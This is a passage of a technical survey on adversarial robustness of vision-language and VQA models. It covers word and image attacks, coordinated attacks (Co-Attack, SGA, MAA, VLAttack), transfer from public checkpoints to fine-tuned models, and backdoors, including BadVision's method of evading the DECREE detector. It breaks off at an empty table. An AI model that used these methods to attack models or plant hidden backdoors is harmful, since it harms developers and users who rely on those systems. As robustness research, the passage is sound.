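One of their examples shows how little this threshold guarantees. When the attack changed "Is this at an event?" to "Is this at an invitational?" for a picture of people in costume at an event, the model answered "no". An invitational is a competition for invited participants, so "no" may well be correct. But the model's explanation was that the picture contained no people, which is false for either question. In another example, "Is this room clean?" became "Is this room neat?" and the answer remained "yes", but the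 explanation was that the room had a toilet and a sink, a failure that a test scoring only the answer would have missed.

Yeh and colleagues also attacked the image, by removing an object instead of changing pixels within a perturbation budget. They looked for objects named in the explanation but not in the question or answer, removed the most frequent one, and used a diffusion model to fill the gap. In one picture, removing a dog from a pond changed the model's answer to "Is this the ocean?" from "no" to "yes".

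Accuracy after object removal was 70.1% on VQA-X and 33.3% on A-OKVQA, two datasets with written explanations. After each of two attacks that perturb image features, it was at least 72.6% on VQA-X and 36.8% on A-OKVQA. The comparison omits unattacked images, so it doesn't show how much each attack lowered accuracy. The explanation scores are harder to interpret. They measure agreement with a reference written for the original image, so a model that described the edited image accurately would lose points for leaving out the removed object.

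As a remedy, Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short statement of background knowledge for each question, and fine-tuned the VQA model to use it. With a statement about what events are, the model again answered "yes" to the question about the invitational. But GPT-4o wrote that statement from the original question, as they confirm for a similar case when discussing limitations, so a defender who receives only the altered question wouldn't have it.

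### Basic questions as graded noise

Huang, Alfadly and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Robustness of Visual Question Answering*, added whole questions instead of replacing words. They appended related "basic questions" to the "main question", which is the one the model should answer. The less similar the basic questions are to the main question, the stronger the noise is supposed to be.

To rank them, Huang and colleagues converted 186,027 questions from an existing VQA dataset into vectors of 4,800 numbers, which form the columns of a matrix $A$. With $b$ as the vector of the main question, they solved a LASSO problem:

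$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\lVert Aw-b\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

The first term favours weighted combinations of stored questions that reproduce the main question. The second penalises the weights so that most become zero, and the remaining weights serve as similarity scores. The main question must not be among the stored ones, because it would receive all the weight.

For "How old is the car?", the top-ranked question was "How old is the truck?" (score 0.295), ahead of "How old is this car?" (0.240). For "What is the cat sitting on?", a question about a giraffe ranked above "What's the cat sitting on?". LASSO weights depend on how the stored questions jointly reproduce $b$, so a near-copy of the main question can get a low weight if other near-copies already contribute the same information. The scores are therefore only a rough measure of noise.

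The method appended the 21 highest-ranked questions in seven groups of three, because most of the models accepted no more than 26 words. Huang and colleagues tested six models, all of which predate pre-trained transformers. The accuracy of LSTM Q+I, a simple early model, fell from 58.02% to 44.47% with the most similar group and to 39.21% with the least similar. The accuracy of HieCoAtt, which applies attention to both the image and the question, fell from 61.81% to 55.22% and 49.54% with the same two groups.

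They condensed the loss into a robustness score:

$$R_{\text{score}}=\text{clamp}_0^1\left(\frac{\sqrt m-\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt m-\sqrt t}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the absolute change in accuracy in percentage points, $t$ is the change below which a model counts as fully robust, and $m$ is the change above which it scores zero. With illustrative values of $t=1$ and $m=25$, HieCoAtt's loss of 6.59 points gives a score of (5 − 2.57)/4 = 0.61, and LSTM Q+I's loss of 13.55 points gives 0.33. Because of the square roots, an extra point of loss lowers the score more when the loss is small. Since $d$ is an absolute value, a gain in accuracy lowers the score as much as an equal loss.

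The added questions may also confuse the model about which question to answer. HieCoAtt's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 79.70% to 70.41% with general basic questions, but only to 76.94% when the basic questions were themselves yes/no questions. On questions with free-form answers, yes/no basic questions lowered accuracy more, from 51.77% to 44.42%, compared with 46.51% for general ones. This suggests the model was partly answering the added questions. The test measures distraction by extra text, which is a real weakness, but it provides little evidence of how the model handles a reworded question.

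### Why two perturbations can work against each other

An attacker who controls both inputs can change both a word and the image. Zhang, Yi and Sang found that this combination can be weaker than one of the changes alone. In one example, perturbing only the image made ALBEF change its output, but perturbing the image and the text independently did not.

A feature vector of two numbers can illustrate the reason, assuming that the effects of the two perturbations add up. Suppose the changed word shifts the model's features by (2, 0), and the image perturbation shifts them by (−1.5, 1). Separately, these shifts have lengths of 2 and 1.8. Together they give (0.5, 1), with a length of 1.1, because they partly cancel. If the image perturbation instead shifted the features by (1.5, 1), that shift would also have a length of 1.8, but the total would be (3.5, 1), with a length of 3.6.

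Co-Attack, the method Zhang, Yi and Sang propose, looks for an image perturbation of the second kind. It changes the text first, because words are harder to optimise, using BERT-Attack with a limit of one word. It then keeps the changed text $t'$ fixed and uses PGD to find the image $x'$ that maximises

$$D\bigl(E(x',t'),E(x,t')\bigr)+\alpha\,D\bigl(E(x',t'),E(x,t)\bigr),$$

where $E$ is the output of the multimodal encoder and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. The first term is the shift caused by the image once the text has changed. In the example it is 1.8 for either image perturbation, so it can't tell them apart. The second term is the total shift from the original pair, and it favours the perturbation that adds to the effect of the changed word. For aligned models such as CLIP, Co-Attack moves the image's features away from both the original image's features and those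 of the changed text.

Zhang, Yi and Sang tested Co-Attack on image-text retrieval, visual entailment and visual grounding (finding the image region that a phrase describes), but not on VQA. The closest of these tasks to VQA is visual entailment, in which ALBEF and TCL take an image and a sentence and classify the image as supporting the sentence, contradicting it or doing neither.

With a perturbation budget of 2/255, changing only the image succeeded on 77.30% of ALBEF's entailment examples. Changing the image and the text without coordination succeeded on 70.57%, and Co-Attack, which coordinates the two changes, succeeded on 79.27%. Coordination gained almost nine points over the uncoordinated attack, but only about two over changing just the image. On TCL the three figures were 72.47%, 66.46% and 76.43%. The two perturbations don't always conflict, though. When Zhang, Yi and Sang attacked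 internal features instead of the output scores, changing both inputs worked better than changing either one, even without coordination.

In all the entailment examples, the image supported the original sentence, but changing a word can make the sentence false. If "a man boards a red bus" becomes "a man boards a blue bus", a model that answers "contradiction" is correct, yet the attack counts as successful. Some of the text changes counted as successful attacks may therefore have produced correct outputs, as with the changed VQA questions above.

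### Making joint attacks transfer

Co-Attack is much less effective on models other than the one used to compute the perturbation. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, traced part of the problem to Co-Attack using a single caption. An image usually has several good captions. The attack may move the image away from one caption on the source model, but the altered image may still be close to another caption on the target model. Lu and colleagues took the Co-Attack examples that had worked on ALBEF and tried them on TCL, where this happened with 50.5% of them.

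Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) uses about five captions per image and works in three steps:

1. It changes one word in each caption to make the caption less similar to the original image.
2. It perturbs the image so that copies at five different sizes all move away from all the changed captions.
3. It goes back to the original caption and changes one word to move the caption away from the perturbed image.

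The step that perturbs the image can be written as

$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_i\sum_s \cos\bigl(f_T(t'_i),\,f_I(g(x',s))\bigr),$$

where $f_T$ and $f_I$ are the text and image encoders and $g(x',s)$ resizes the image by a factor $s$, from 0.5 to 1.5. The different captions and sizes make the perturbation less dependent on how the source model matches one particular pair.

The table gives attack success rates for image-to-text retrieval with perturbations computed on ALBEF. An attack succeeds if a correct caption no longer comes first. The budget is 2/255 for the image and one word for the text.

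| Attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP with a transformer image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (PGD) | 52.45% | 3.06% | 8.96% |
| Text only (BERT-Attack) | 11.57% | 12.64% | 29.33% |
| Both, without coordination | 65.69% | 17.60% | 31.17% |
| Co-Attack | 77.16% | 15.21% | 23.60% |
| SGA | 97.24% | 45.42% | 33.38% |

SGA transfers far better from ALBEF to TCL, which has the same structure. On CLIP, however, it is only four points better than changing one word and leaving the image alone, and Co-Attack is worse than the one-word change. The image perturbation accounts for most of the attacks' success on ALBEF but adds little when the target is a different type of model.

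Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025), in *MAA*, suggest that text changes transfer well because most of these models use the same text encoder. Changes in meaning may also contribute, since any good retrieval model should rank a caption lower if a changed word makes it false.

The Meticulous Adversarial Attack (MAA) concentrates on the image. A vision transformer cuts every image along the same grid, so a perturbation can come to depend on where the source model's patch borders fall. MAA enlarges the image by a random factor of up to two and moves a cropping window across it, partly in steps smaller than a patch, so the borders fall in different places. It then pushes the crops' features away from those of the original image at many layers of the encoder, and away from the caption. It still uses BERT-Attack for the text.

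With CLIP as the source model and a budget of 4/255, MAA succeeded on 31.80% of image-to-text retrievals on ALBEF and 41.10% on TCL. SGA reached 14.86% and 16.26%, and changing one word alone reached 9.18% and 9.59%. Most of MAA's advantage came from the resized crops. Without them, its success rate fell to 12.62% on ALBEF and 13.91% on TCL. With ALBEF as the source and TCL as the target, MAA's lead over SGA was smaller, at 75.87% against 64.17%.

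Neither SGA nor MAA was tested on VQA, and their objectives don't apply to it directly. Both push an image away from a text that describes it, but a question such as "What colour is the bus?" doesn't describe the image as a caption does. An attacker could still use captions to compute the image perturbation and then apply it to a VQA model. *VLATTACK* and *VQAttack* were tested directly on VQA. *VLATTACK* alternates between changing the image and the text, while *VQAttack* updates words as it perturbs the image.

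Captioning involves no question for the attacker to change, so it gives some indication of how such image perturbations would affect a model that writes text. Images that MAA perturbed using ALBEF lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 131.43 to 84.03. Results for the older attacks conflict. Lu and colleagues found that SGA damaged BLIP's captions more than Co-Attack did, with a score of 116.0 against 125.5, whereas Zhang, Bai and Huang measured 128.99 for SGA and 112.73 for Co-Attack. Zhang, Bai and Huang allowed a perturbation budget twice as large, which should have made SGA stronger, so the differences probably reflect implementation as well as the attacks themselves.

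## What a fine-tuned model inherits from a public checkpoint

SGA and MAA transferred between separately trained models. A fine-tuned model is more similar to its source checkpoint than those models are to each other. Developers choose a checkpoint because its features are already useful, and fine-tuning often changes those features only slightly. An attacker can therefore expect a perturbation that changes the checkpoint's features to change the private model's features too, even if the private model has a new answer head.

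### Why a perturbation carries over

Let $F_0(x)$ be the features that the checkpoint computes from image $x$, $F_1(x)$ the features after fine-tuning, and $r(x)=F_1(x)-F_0(x)$ the change that fine-tuning made. For a perturbed image $x'$,

$$F_1(x')-F_1(x)=\bigl[F_0(x')-F_0(x)\bigr]+\bigl[r(x')-r(x)\bigr].$$

The left side is the shift in the private model's features. The attacker can compute the first bracket, the shift in the checkpoint's features, but not the second. Fine-tuning stops the perturbation only if the second bracket cancels much of the first. Large changes to the features aren't enough. The second bracket would be zero, and the perturbation would carry over in full, if fine-tuning added the same vector to every image's features or if the developer froze the encoder.

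This invented example uses features of two numbers:

| | Clean image | Perturbed image | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−4, 1) |
| Change made by fine-tuning | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.2) | (0.5, −0.3) |
| Fine-tuned model | (3.5, 1.5) | (0, 2.2) | (−3.5, 0.7) |

Fine-tuning reduces the feature shift only from 4.1 to 3.6. If the new answer head computes the margin for "red" as the first feature minus the second, the margin falls from 2.0 to −2.2 and the model answers incorrectly. If the margin for "Is there a bus?" is twice the second feature minus one, it rises from 2.0 to 3.4 and the answer stays correct. A large shift in the features makes an error likely, but the result depends on which features the head uses for the question.

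### A loss without labels or an answer head

An ordinary attack raises the loss $L(h(F_0(x')),y)$, where $h$ is the answer head and $y$ the correct answer. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_{x'}L = J(x')^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(h(z),y)\big|_{z=F_0(x')}.$$

The matrix $J$ describes how each feature responds to each colour value, and the checkpoint's weights are enough to compute it. Only the other factor, which gives the direction in feature space that makes the answer worse, depends on $h$ and $y$.

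A feature-level loss replaces that direction with one that leads away from the clean image's own features. A common choice is to minimise the cosine similarity

$$C(x')=\frac{F_0(x')\cdot F_0(x)}{\lVert F_0(x')\rVert\,\lVert F_0(x)\rVert}.$$

The attacker gets both feature vectors by running the checkpoint on the two images, together with the question if the features come from a multimodal encoder. The similarity is highest when $x'=x$, so the gradient there is zero. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by starting from random noise within the budget.

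An attacker who ignores the head may put some of the budget into features that the head doesn't use. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) measured how much this weakens attacks on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. They froze the encoder and trained one head for classification and another for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. An attack through the classification head reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 0.0%, and a feature-level attack on the patch tokens reduced it to 0.1%. An attack through the segmentation head reduced the segmentation score from 81.4 to 9.2, and the same feature-level attack reduced it to 11.6.

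The feature-level attack, which ignores the task heads, was also more general. It reduced classification accuracy further than perturbations computed through the segmentation head, which left accuracy at 40.6%. Because the encoder was frozen, this test doesn't measure how much protection fine-tuning gives.

### Fine-tuned against independently trained networks

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, isolated the effect of inheritance on small image classifiers. They attacked a target network with images perturbed on a source network, and varied how the two were related:

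- **Independent:** the researchers trained both networks from random weights.
- **Common start:** they fine-tuned both networks from a third one.
- **Direct descent:** they fine-tuned the target from the source.

In one task, the source network learned handwritten digits from 60,000 images and the target network learned digits from another collection. The attack used the fast gradient sign method and could change each pixel by up to 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 16 brightness levels. On images that the target had classified correctly before the attack, its accuracy under attack was above 80% when it was trained independently of the source, 70.59% when both networks started from the same weights, and 17.53% when the target was fine-tuned from the source.

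This is strong evidence that descent from the source model matters, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The target was fine-tuned on only 74 images, which probably left its features very close to the source's. The two models also had the same ten classes, so the attack could use the source's labels and output layer.

Fine-tuning made the networks look more robust under direct attack. On a digit task with a different source, white-box accuracy at the same budget was 50.86% for a network trained from scratch and 84.96% for a fine-tuned one. But in the task with 74 images, perturbations computed on the source did more damage than those computed on the target. A white-box attacker could reuse the source's perturbations, so the strongest white-box attack must do at least as much damage. The one-step attack must therefore have missed weaknesses in the fine-tuned network, which may explain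 part of its apparent robustness.

### Whether full fine-tuning breaks the link

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvEncoder, an attack that computes a single perturbation for all images. It trains a generator to push perturbed images away from the clean ones in the encoder's feature space and to alter their fine texture, while keeping the change small. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 14 types of self-supervised encoder, which are trained without labels. For encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the attack used a perturbation budget of 10/255, and each encoder's average success rate across four classification datasets was between 67% and 83%.

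Zhou and colleagues also observed the effect represented by the second bracket of the equation above. Perturbations from an older method moved images out of their class in the checkpoint's feature space, but the downstream model classified many of them correctly because training on the new task had moved the class boundaries. AdvEncoder therefore tries to push images much further away. Zhou and colleagues report, with results plotted as curves, that it stayed effective after they fully fine-tuned one of the encoders and after they pruned between 10% and 70% of the weights. They describe the fine-tuning as using a small amount of data, so it was probably a mild test. All of AdvEncoder's results concern image classification or retrieval.

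Zheng and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods in more detail, also on image classifiers. Their Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA) lowers the cosine similarity of each token with its clean counterpart, averaged over the tokens, and chooses the layers to attack as follows:

1. It attacks the first layer and stops if the similarity there falls below 0.25.
2. Otherwise it starts again and attacks all layers from a third of the way up, which in a twelve-layer model means layers 4 to 12.
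3. It picks the four layers whose similarity fell furthest, starts once more and attacks only those.

Which layers were most vulnerable depended on how the checkpoint had been trained. They were the earliest layers in MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image; the middle layers in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2; and the last layers in AugReg, which learns from labels. *VLATTACK* applies a related block-wise loss to VQA models.

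Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned each of these three checkpoints on ten datasets, either fully or with one of two parameter-efficient methods. LoRA freezes each pre-trained matrix $W$ and learns a low-rank addition $BA$, so the layer uses $W+BA$. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2% as many as $W$. AdaptFormer freezes the original weights and trains small extra modules beside the feed-forward layers. With a budget of 10/255, DTA's average success rate was 93.11% after full fine-tuning, 95.22% after LoRA and 95.32% after AdaptFormer. The researchers conclude that typical parameter-efficient methods leave a model more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does because they keep the pre-trained weights fixed.

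The difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA is small, and two of the 30 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, both starting from DINO, account for about 1.9 of the 2.1 points. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, DTA's success rate was 37.09% after full fine-tuning and 78.00% after LoRA. On the CIFAR-10 object dataset, it was 74.82% and 90.31%. For AugReg, full fine-tuning was slightly worse than LoRA. The measure also leaves little room for differences because it counts every error on the test set, including errors the model made before the attack. On a ten-class dataset, random guessing would give an attack success rate of about 90%.

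The fine-tuning methods differ more under weaker attacks. PAP, an older attack that uses one perturbation for all images, succeeded in 50.72% of cases after full fine-tuning, 63.22% after LoRA and 66.50% after AdaptFormer. When Zheng and colleagues started from an adversarially trained checkpoint, DTA's success rate fell well below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. A fine-tuned model can thus inherit robustness too. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tests encoders trained for robustness inside LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

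Pulfer and colleagues found a far larger difference. They fine-tuned three encoders on ImageNet, either fully or with LoRA, and attacked them using the original public versions. The table shows their accuracies as error rates so they can be compared with Zheng and colleagues' measure. All the figures are for image classification.

| Attack | Checkpoint | Errors after full fine-tuning | Errors after LoRA |
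|---|---|---|---|
| DTA (Zheng and colleagues) | MAE | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| DTA | DINO | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| Feature-level attack (Pulfer and colleagues) | MAE | 12.7% | 84.4% |
| Feature-level attack | DINOv2 | 7.6% | 89.6% |
| Feature-level attack | MSN | 15.5% | 86.0% |

Both studies include MAE, and their results for full fine-tuning are 82 points apart. Several differences in design could explain this:

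- **Size of the perturbation.** Pulfer and colleagues aimed for a root-mean-square change of about 2.55 brightness levels. DTA's sign steps push most colour values towards its limit of 10, so its average change is probably several times larger.
- **Layers.** Pulfer and colleagues attacked the encoder's output features. DTA searches for the most vulnerable layers, which in MAE are the early ones, and early features may change less during fine-tuning.
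- **Training data.** ImageNet has more than a million training images, many more than the datasets Zheng and colleagues used, so the weights had more opportunity to move.

Zheng and colleagues also tuned the settings of every attack and reported the best result, which a real attacker without feedback from the target couldn't do. Most plausibly, full fine-tuning can protect a model against small perturbations of the checkpoint's final features, but an attacker with a larger budget and a better choice of layers can overcome much of that protection. The studies' results are consistent for LoRA, which left error rates above 80% in every row of the table.

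None of these tests uses VQA, where a model can also rely on the question, so the LoRA figures can't be taken as success rates for VQA models. The language model in an LVLM adds further uncertainty. For text-only models, *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that LoRA increased robustness in some cases and reduced it in others.

Text models inherit weaknesses from their checkpoints as well. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, selected 10 chains of models from Hugging Face, each model fine-tuned from the one before. Of the altered texts that fooled an upstream model, 71.3% also fooled the model fine-tuned from it. Altered questions that fool a checkpoint might similarly fool a VQA model fine-tuned from it, but the study tested text classifiers, and fine-tuning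 for VQA also changes how the model combines text with an image.

### What carries over to captioning and VQA

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, did test VQA. Their attack, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), takes a public CLIP vision encoder and lowers the cosine similarity of every token with its clean counterpart, at every layer:

$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_l\sum_p \cos\bigl(f_l^{\,p}(x),\,f_l^{\,p}(x')\bigr),$$

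where $f_l^{\,p}$ is the vector for token $p$ after layer $l$. Comparing tokens one by one spreads the damage over the whole image, which is useful when the attacker doesn't know which region matters. The attack ran for 250 steps with a budget of 8/255, resizing the image at random as it went. It used no captions, questions or answers.

The table shows CIDEr scores for captions and VQA scores on 5,046 questions from OK-VQA. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-L are two versions of the CLIP encoder. Feature distance is an older attack that increases the straight-line distance between clean and perturbed features.

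| Attack and source encoder | OpenFlamingo, captions | OpenFlamingo, VQA | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 31.9 | 106.9 | 54.1 |
| Feature distance, ViT-B/16 | 71.1 | 28.3 | 101.1 | 52.6 |
| PRM, ViT-B/16 | 45.3 | 20.8 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| PRM, ConvNeXt-L | 63.5 | 26.6 | 84.7 | 50.2 |

Both LVLMs use ViT-L/14, a CLIP encoder that is larger than the one the researchers used to compute the perturbation and has its own weights. The table therefore measures what models share through similar pre-training, and it probably understates what an attacker with the LVLMs' own encoder could do. Hu and colleagues' segmentation results support this. They attacked two segmentation systems that come in both encoder sizes. PRM with ViT-B/16 left 11% and 12% of the clean score on the ViT-B versions, but 25% and 35% on the ViT-L versions.

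Similar pre-training helps perturbations transfer. Those from encoders with the same architecture but trained to classify images transferred much less well than those from CLIP.

With ViT-B/16 as the source, the two LVLMs kept about 67% of their VQA scores on average, but only about 53% of their caption scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that VQA models use linguistic shortcuts, the language prior discussed earlier, and so depend less on the image. This is plausible, but the caption metric, CIDEr, is on a different scale from the VQA score, and without scores for a blank image the size of the effect is unclear. The white-box attack described earlier showed that OpenFlamingo isn't robust to image changes in general. PRM finds less damaging changes because it has neither the target's weights nor its answers.

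Pulfer and colleagues attacked the LVLM PaliGemma through its own SigLIP encoder, without using its language model. At a root-mean-square change of about 2.55 levels, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 72.5% to 38.7% on counting questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on "other" questions, such as those about colours and objects. Accuracy on yes/no questions, which are easier to guess, fell only from 95.9% to 76.0%, and was still 67.5% when the allowed change was about 4.5 levels.

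### Backdoors in fine-tuning data

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants deliberately during training, unlike the accidental weaknesses described so far. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can plant the backdoor through a developer's fine-tuning data or in a checkpoint the developer downloads.

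*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer et al., 2021) describes a backdoor for VQA that needs two triggers at once, a small patch in the image and the word "consider" in the question. A developer who tests suspicious patches and suspicious words separately would not notice the backdoor.

To learn this rule, a model needs poisoned examples that pair both triggers with the attacker's answer, and others that pair only one trigger with the correct answer. Without the single-trigger examples, it could learn to respond to the word alone, which is much easier for it to detect than a patch that the vision component may barely represent.

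The results show this difficulty. The researchers tried a solid-colour patch and one whose pattern they had optimised for the purpose.

| Patch | Accuracy on clean inputs | Success with both triggers | Patch alone | Word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid colour | 60.66% | 78.47% | 0.05% | 22.69% |
| Optimised | 60.70% | 98.29% | 0.22% | 1.09% |

With the solid patch, the word "consider" alone triggered the backdoor in more than a fifth of cases, so an honest user who happened to write it might expose the backdoor. The optimised patch nearly removed this problem and made the backdoor more reliable. Clean accuracy was almost the same for both, so a developer couldn't tell the stronger backdoor from the weaker one with an ordinary test set.

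### Backdoors in a vision encoder

An attacker who publishes a tampered encoder doesn't need to know which questions or answers the final system will use. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents one such attack, BadVision. It makes a large vision-language model treat any image with the trigger as if it were a target picture chosen by the attacker, such as a cat lying on a carpet.

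BadVision first freezes the clean encoder $F_0$ and searches for a single perturbation $\Delta$ of at most 8/255 that moves the features of many different images towards those of the target picture $x^*$. This perturbation is the trigger. The attack then fine-tunes the encoder into a backdoored version $F_b$ by minimising, averaged over 5,000 images,

$$-\cos\bigl(F_b(x+\Delta),F_0(x^*)\bigr)-\lambda_1\cos\bigl(F_b(x),F_0(x)\bigr)-\lambda_2\cos\bigl(F_b(x+\delta),F_0(x+\delta)\bigr).$$

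The first term links the trigger to the target picture. The second keeps the features of clean images as they were. The third is meant to evade detection. A backdoored encoder tends to be unusually sensitive, and even small perturbations other than the trigger can make the features of different images cluster together. The DECREE detector searches for such perturbations. During training, BadVision finds one of them, $\delta$, and trains the encoder to respond to it as the clean encoder would. DECREE flags encoders that score below 0.1, so it missed both backdoored encoders, which scored 0.220 and 0.498.

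Liu and Zhang put their backdoored encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. On images from VQAv2, the trigger made LLaVA's captions mention the target's main concept in 100% of cases and MiniGPT-4's in 99%. Similar universal perturbations on untampered encoders did so in only 26% and 3% of cases, so most of the effect came from the change to the weights.

With the trigger present, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 and GQA, another VQA dataset, was nearly 35%. It was 54% on yes/no-type questions, about what guessing would give, and 14.73% on open-ended ones. Without the trigger, LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by 1.4 points on average. The backdoor also worked in the larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA without further training, because the attack had changed only the encoder. An existing attack that poisons the data for training the whole LVLM needed a separate run for each model, and its success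 rate fell from 86.3% on the smaller LLaVA to 65.7% on the larger.

### Which backdoors survive further training

When a developer trains only an alignment module or a language model on top of a frozen encoder, the encoder's response to the trigger can't change. The later layers could in principle learn to ignore the altered features, but clean training data never contains the trigger, so it doesn't train them to do so. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 both keep the vision encoder frozen during training, so their results confirm that the backdoor survives in the easiest case for the attacker.

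The effect of fine-tuning the encoder is less clear. The trigger is still absent from the data, so the training loss doesn't directly penalise the backdoor, which would weaken only as a side effect of other weight changes. LoRA on the encoder would probably leave more of the backdoor intact than full fine-tuning, by analogy with the classification results above, although those concern ordinary perturbations. In BadVision, Liu and Zhang optimise the trigger first so that the backdoor needs only small weight changes, which helps to hide it but may also make it easier for full fine-tuning to overwrite. A developer could check this by fine-tuning a backdoored encoder on clean VQA data and measuring the trigger's success rate after each epoch.

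A model learns a backdoor in its fine-tuning data during the last stage of training, so the backdoor only has to survive further training if somebody fine-tunes the model again. Starting from a clean checkpoint does not reduce this risk.

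## VLAttack: attacking a fine-tuned model through its own checkpoint

Most of the fine-tuned models in the previous section were image classifiers. Yin and colleagues designed VLAttack for VQA and other models that combine images with text. They assume that the developer has fine-tuned every weight, the case on which the classifier studies disagreed most.

### What the attacker has

The attacker can compute gradients through the public checkpoint $F$ but can't see the weights of the target $S$. But they can send $S$ an image and a question, as any user could, and read the answer.

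The attacker doesn't need to know the correct answer, because VLAttack compares each new answer with the one $S$ gave for the original image and question, and stops when they differ. In the experiments, the original answer was always correct. The attack requires a checkpoint very similar in structure to the target, an assumption the researchers list as a limitation.

### The block-wise similarity loss

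To change the image, VLAttack uses a feature-level loss that Yin and colleagues call the block-wise similarity attack (BSA). Let $V_l^{\,p}(x)$ be the vector for token $p$ after block $l$ of the vision encoder, and $E_k^{\,q}(x,t)$ the vector for image token $q$ after block $k$ of the multimodal encoder. The attack uses PGD to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x')=\sum_l\sum_p\cos\bigl(V_l^{\,p}(x),V_l^{\,p}(x')\bigr)+\sum_k\sum_q\cos\bigl(E_k^{\,q}(x,t),E_k^{\,q}(x',t)\bigr).$$

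The double sum over $V$ covers every token in every block of the vision encoder and doesn't involve the question. If the vision encoder is a convolutional network, as in UniTAB, each position in its grid of features counts as a token. The double sum over $E$ does the same for the multimodal encoder, where the image's vectors also contain information from the question. This part of the loss therefore favours perturbations that disturb what the model has extracted for this question.

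Each term starts at 1 and can fall to −1. In the two-number example from the previous section, the perturbation moved the checkpoint's features from (3, 1) to (−1, 2), which lowered the cosine from 1 to −0.14. For the 384 by 640 photograph of the bus, ViLT has 240 patch tokens and twelve layers, so the multimodal sum alone has 2,880 terms.

The formula fits some models better than others. ViLT has no vision encoder beyond the single matrix multiplication that produces the patch tokens, so almost all of its loss comes from the multimodal sum. BLIP's multimodal encoder processes only word vectors and brings in the image through cross-attention, so its multimodal sum presumably compares the word vectors.

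Yin and colleagues attack every block because they expect full fine-tuning to change an encoder's final output considerably, which would make it a poor target on its own. This is plausible and agrees with the earlier finding that attacking MAE's final features barely affected the fully fine-tuned model. But the ablation they cite as support compares one encoder with two, so it doesn't test whether attacking every block works better than attacking only the last.

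VLAttack also gives every block the same weight per token. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with VLAttack, objects that some layers influence the output more than others. It weights each layer by the cosine similarity between its class token and that of the top layer. In an ablation on image-text retrieval, removing these weights made the attack less effective, but the ablation did not cover VQA.

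### From the image to the question to both

VLAttack tries the least intrusive changes first, in three stages:

1. **Image attack.** It adds random noise to the image and runs 20 PGD steps on the loss above. It then submits the perturbed image with the original question.
2. **Text attack.** If the answer hasn't changed, VLAttack goes back to the original image and uses BERT-Attack to generate questions with one substituted word. It discards any whose similarity to the original is below 0.95 and submits the rest one at a time.
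3. **Alternating search.** If no substitution works alone, VLAttack ranks the stored questions by similarity to the original. It submits the most similar one with the perturbed image. If that fails, it runs a few more PGD steps with this question in the loss and submits the pair again. It then moves on to the next question and continues from the latest image.

The alternating search shares out the remaining image steps equally. With $N$ steps in total, $N_s$ of them used in the image attack and $n$ stored questions, it tries

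$$K=\min(N-N_s,\ n)\quad\text{questions, with}\quad N_k=\left\lfloor\frac{N-N_s}{K}\right\rfloor\quad\text{steps for each.}$$

Yin and colleagues used $N=40$ and $N_s=20$. If five questions pass the similarity threshold, each gets 20/5 = 4 image steps. The table gives the maximum number of queries to the target for this case and three others. These counts are calculated from the algorithm and include one query to learn the original answer.

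| Stored questions | Questions tried in the search | Image steps for each | Image steps in all | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; 20 more steps with the original question | – | 40 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 38 | 11 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 40 | 17 |
| 30 | 20 | 1 | 40 | 72 |

The step size was 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels if colour values run from 0 to 1. A colour value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the edge of the 16-level budget after seven steps, so most of the 40 steps serve to revise the direction of the changes.

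During the search, the loss appears to compare the features of the new image and question with those of the original pair, so it rewards the total shift, as Co-Attack does.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is what a table is made of, and neither the image attack nor the text attack changes the answer. The search begins with "What material is the table make of?" and, if that fails, tries "What materials is the table made of?" Each question gets six image steps, the same number it would get if three questions were stored. Both questions are ungrammatical but have the same correct answer, so a changed answer would be a real error. In another example, replacing "kid" with "child" has no effect, but replacing "small" with "cute" changes the answer. "Cute" isn't a synonym of "small", but it passed the 0.95 threshold.

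### Success rates on VQAv2

The table gives attack success rates on 5,000 VQAv2 samples per model, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and at most one changed word. SSP and FDA are older attacks that perturb image features, and the table includes whichever did better on each model.

| Target | Best older image attack | BSA (image only) | BERT-Attack (text only) | Co-Attack | VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
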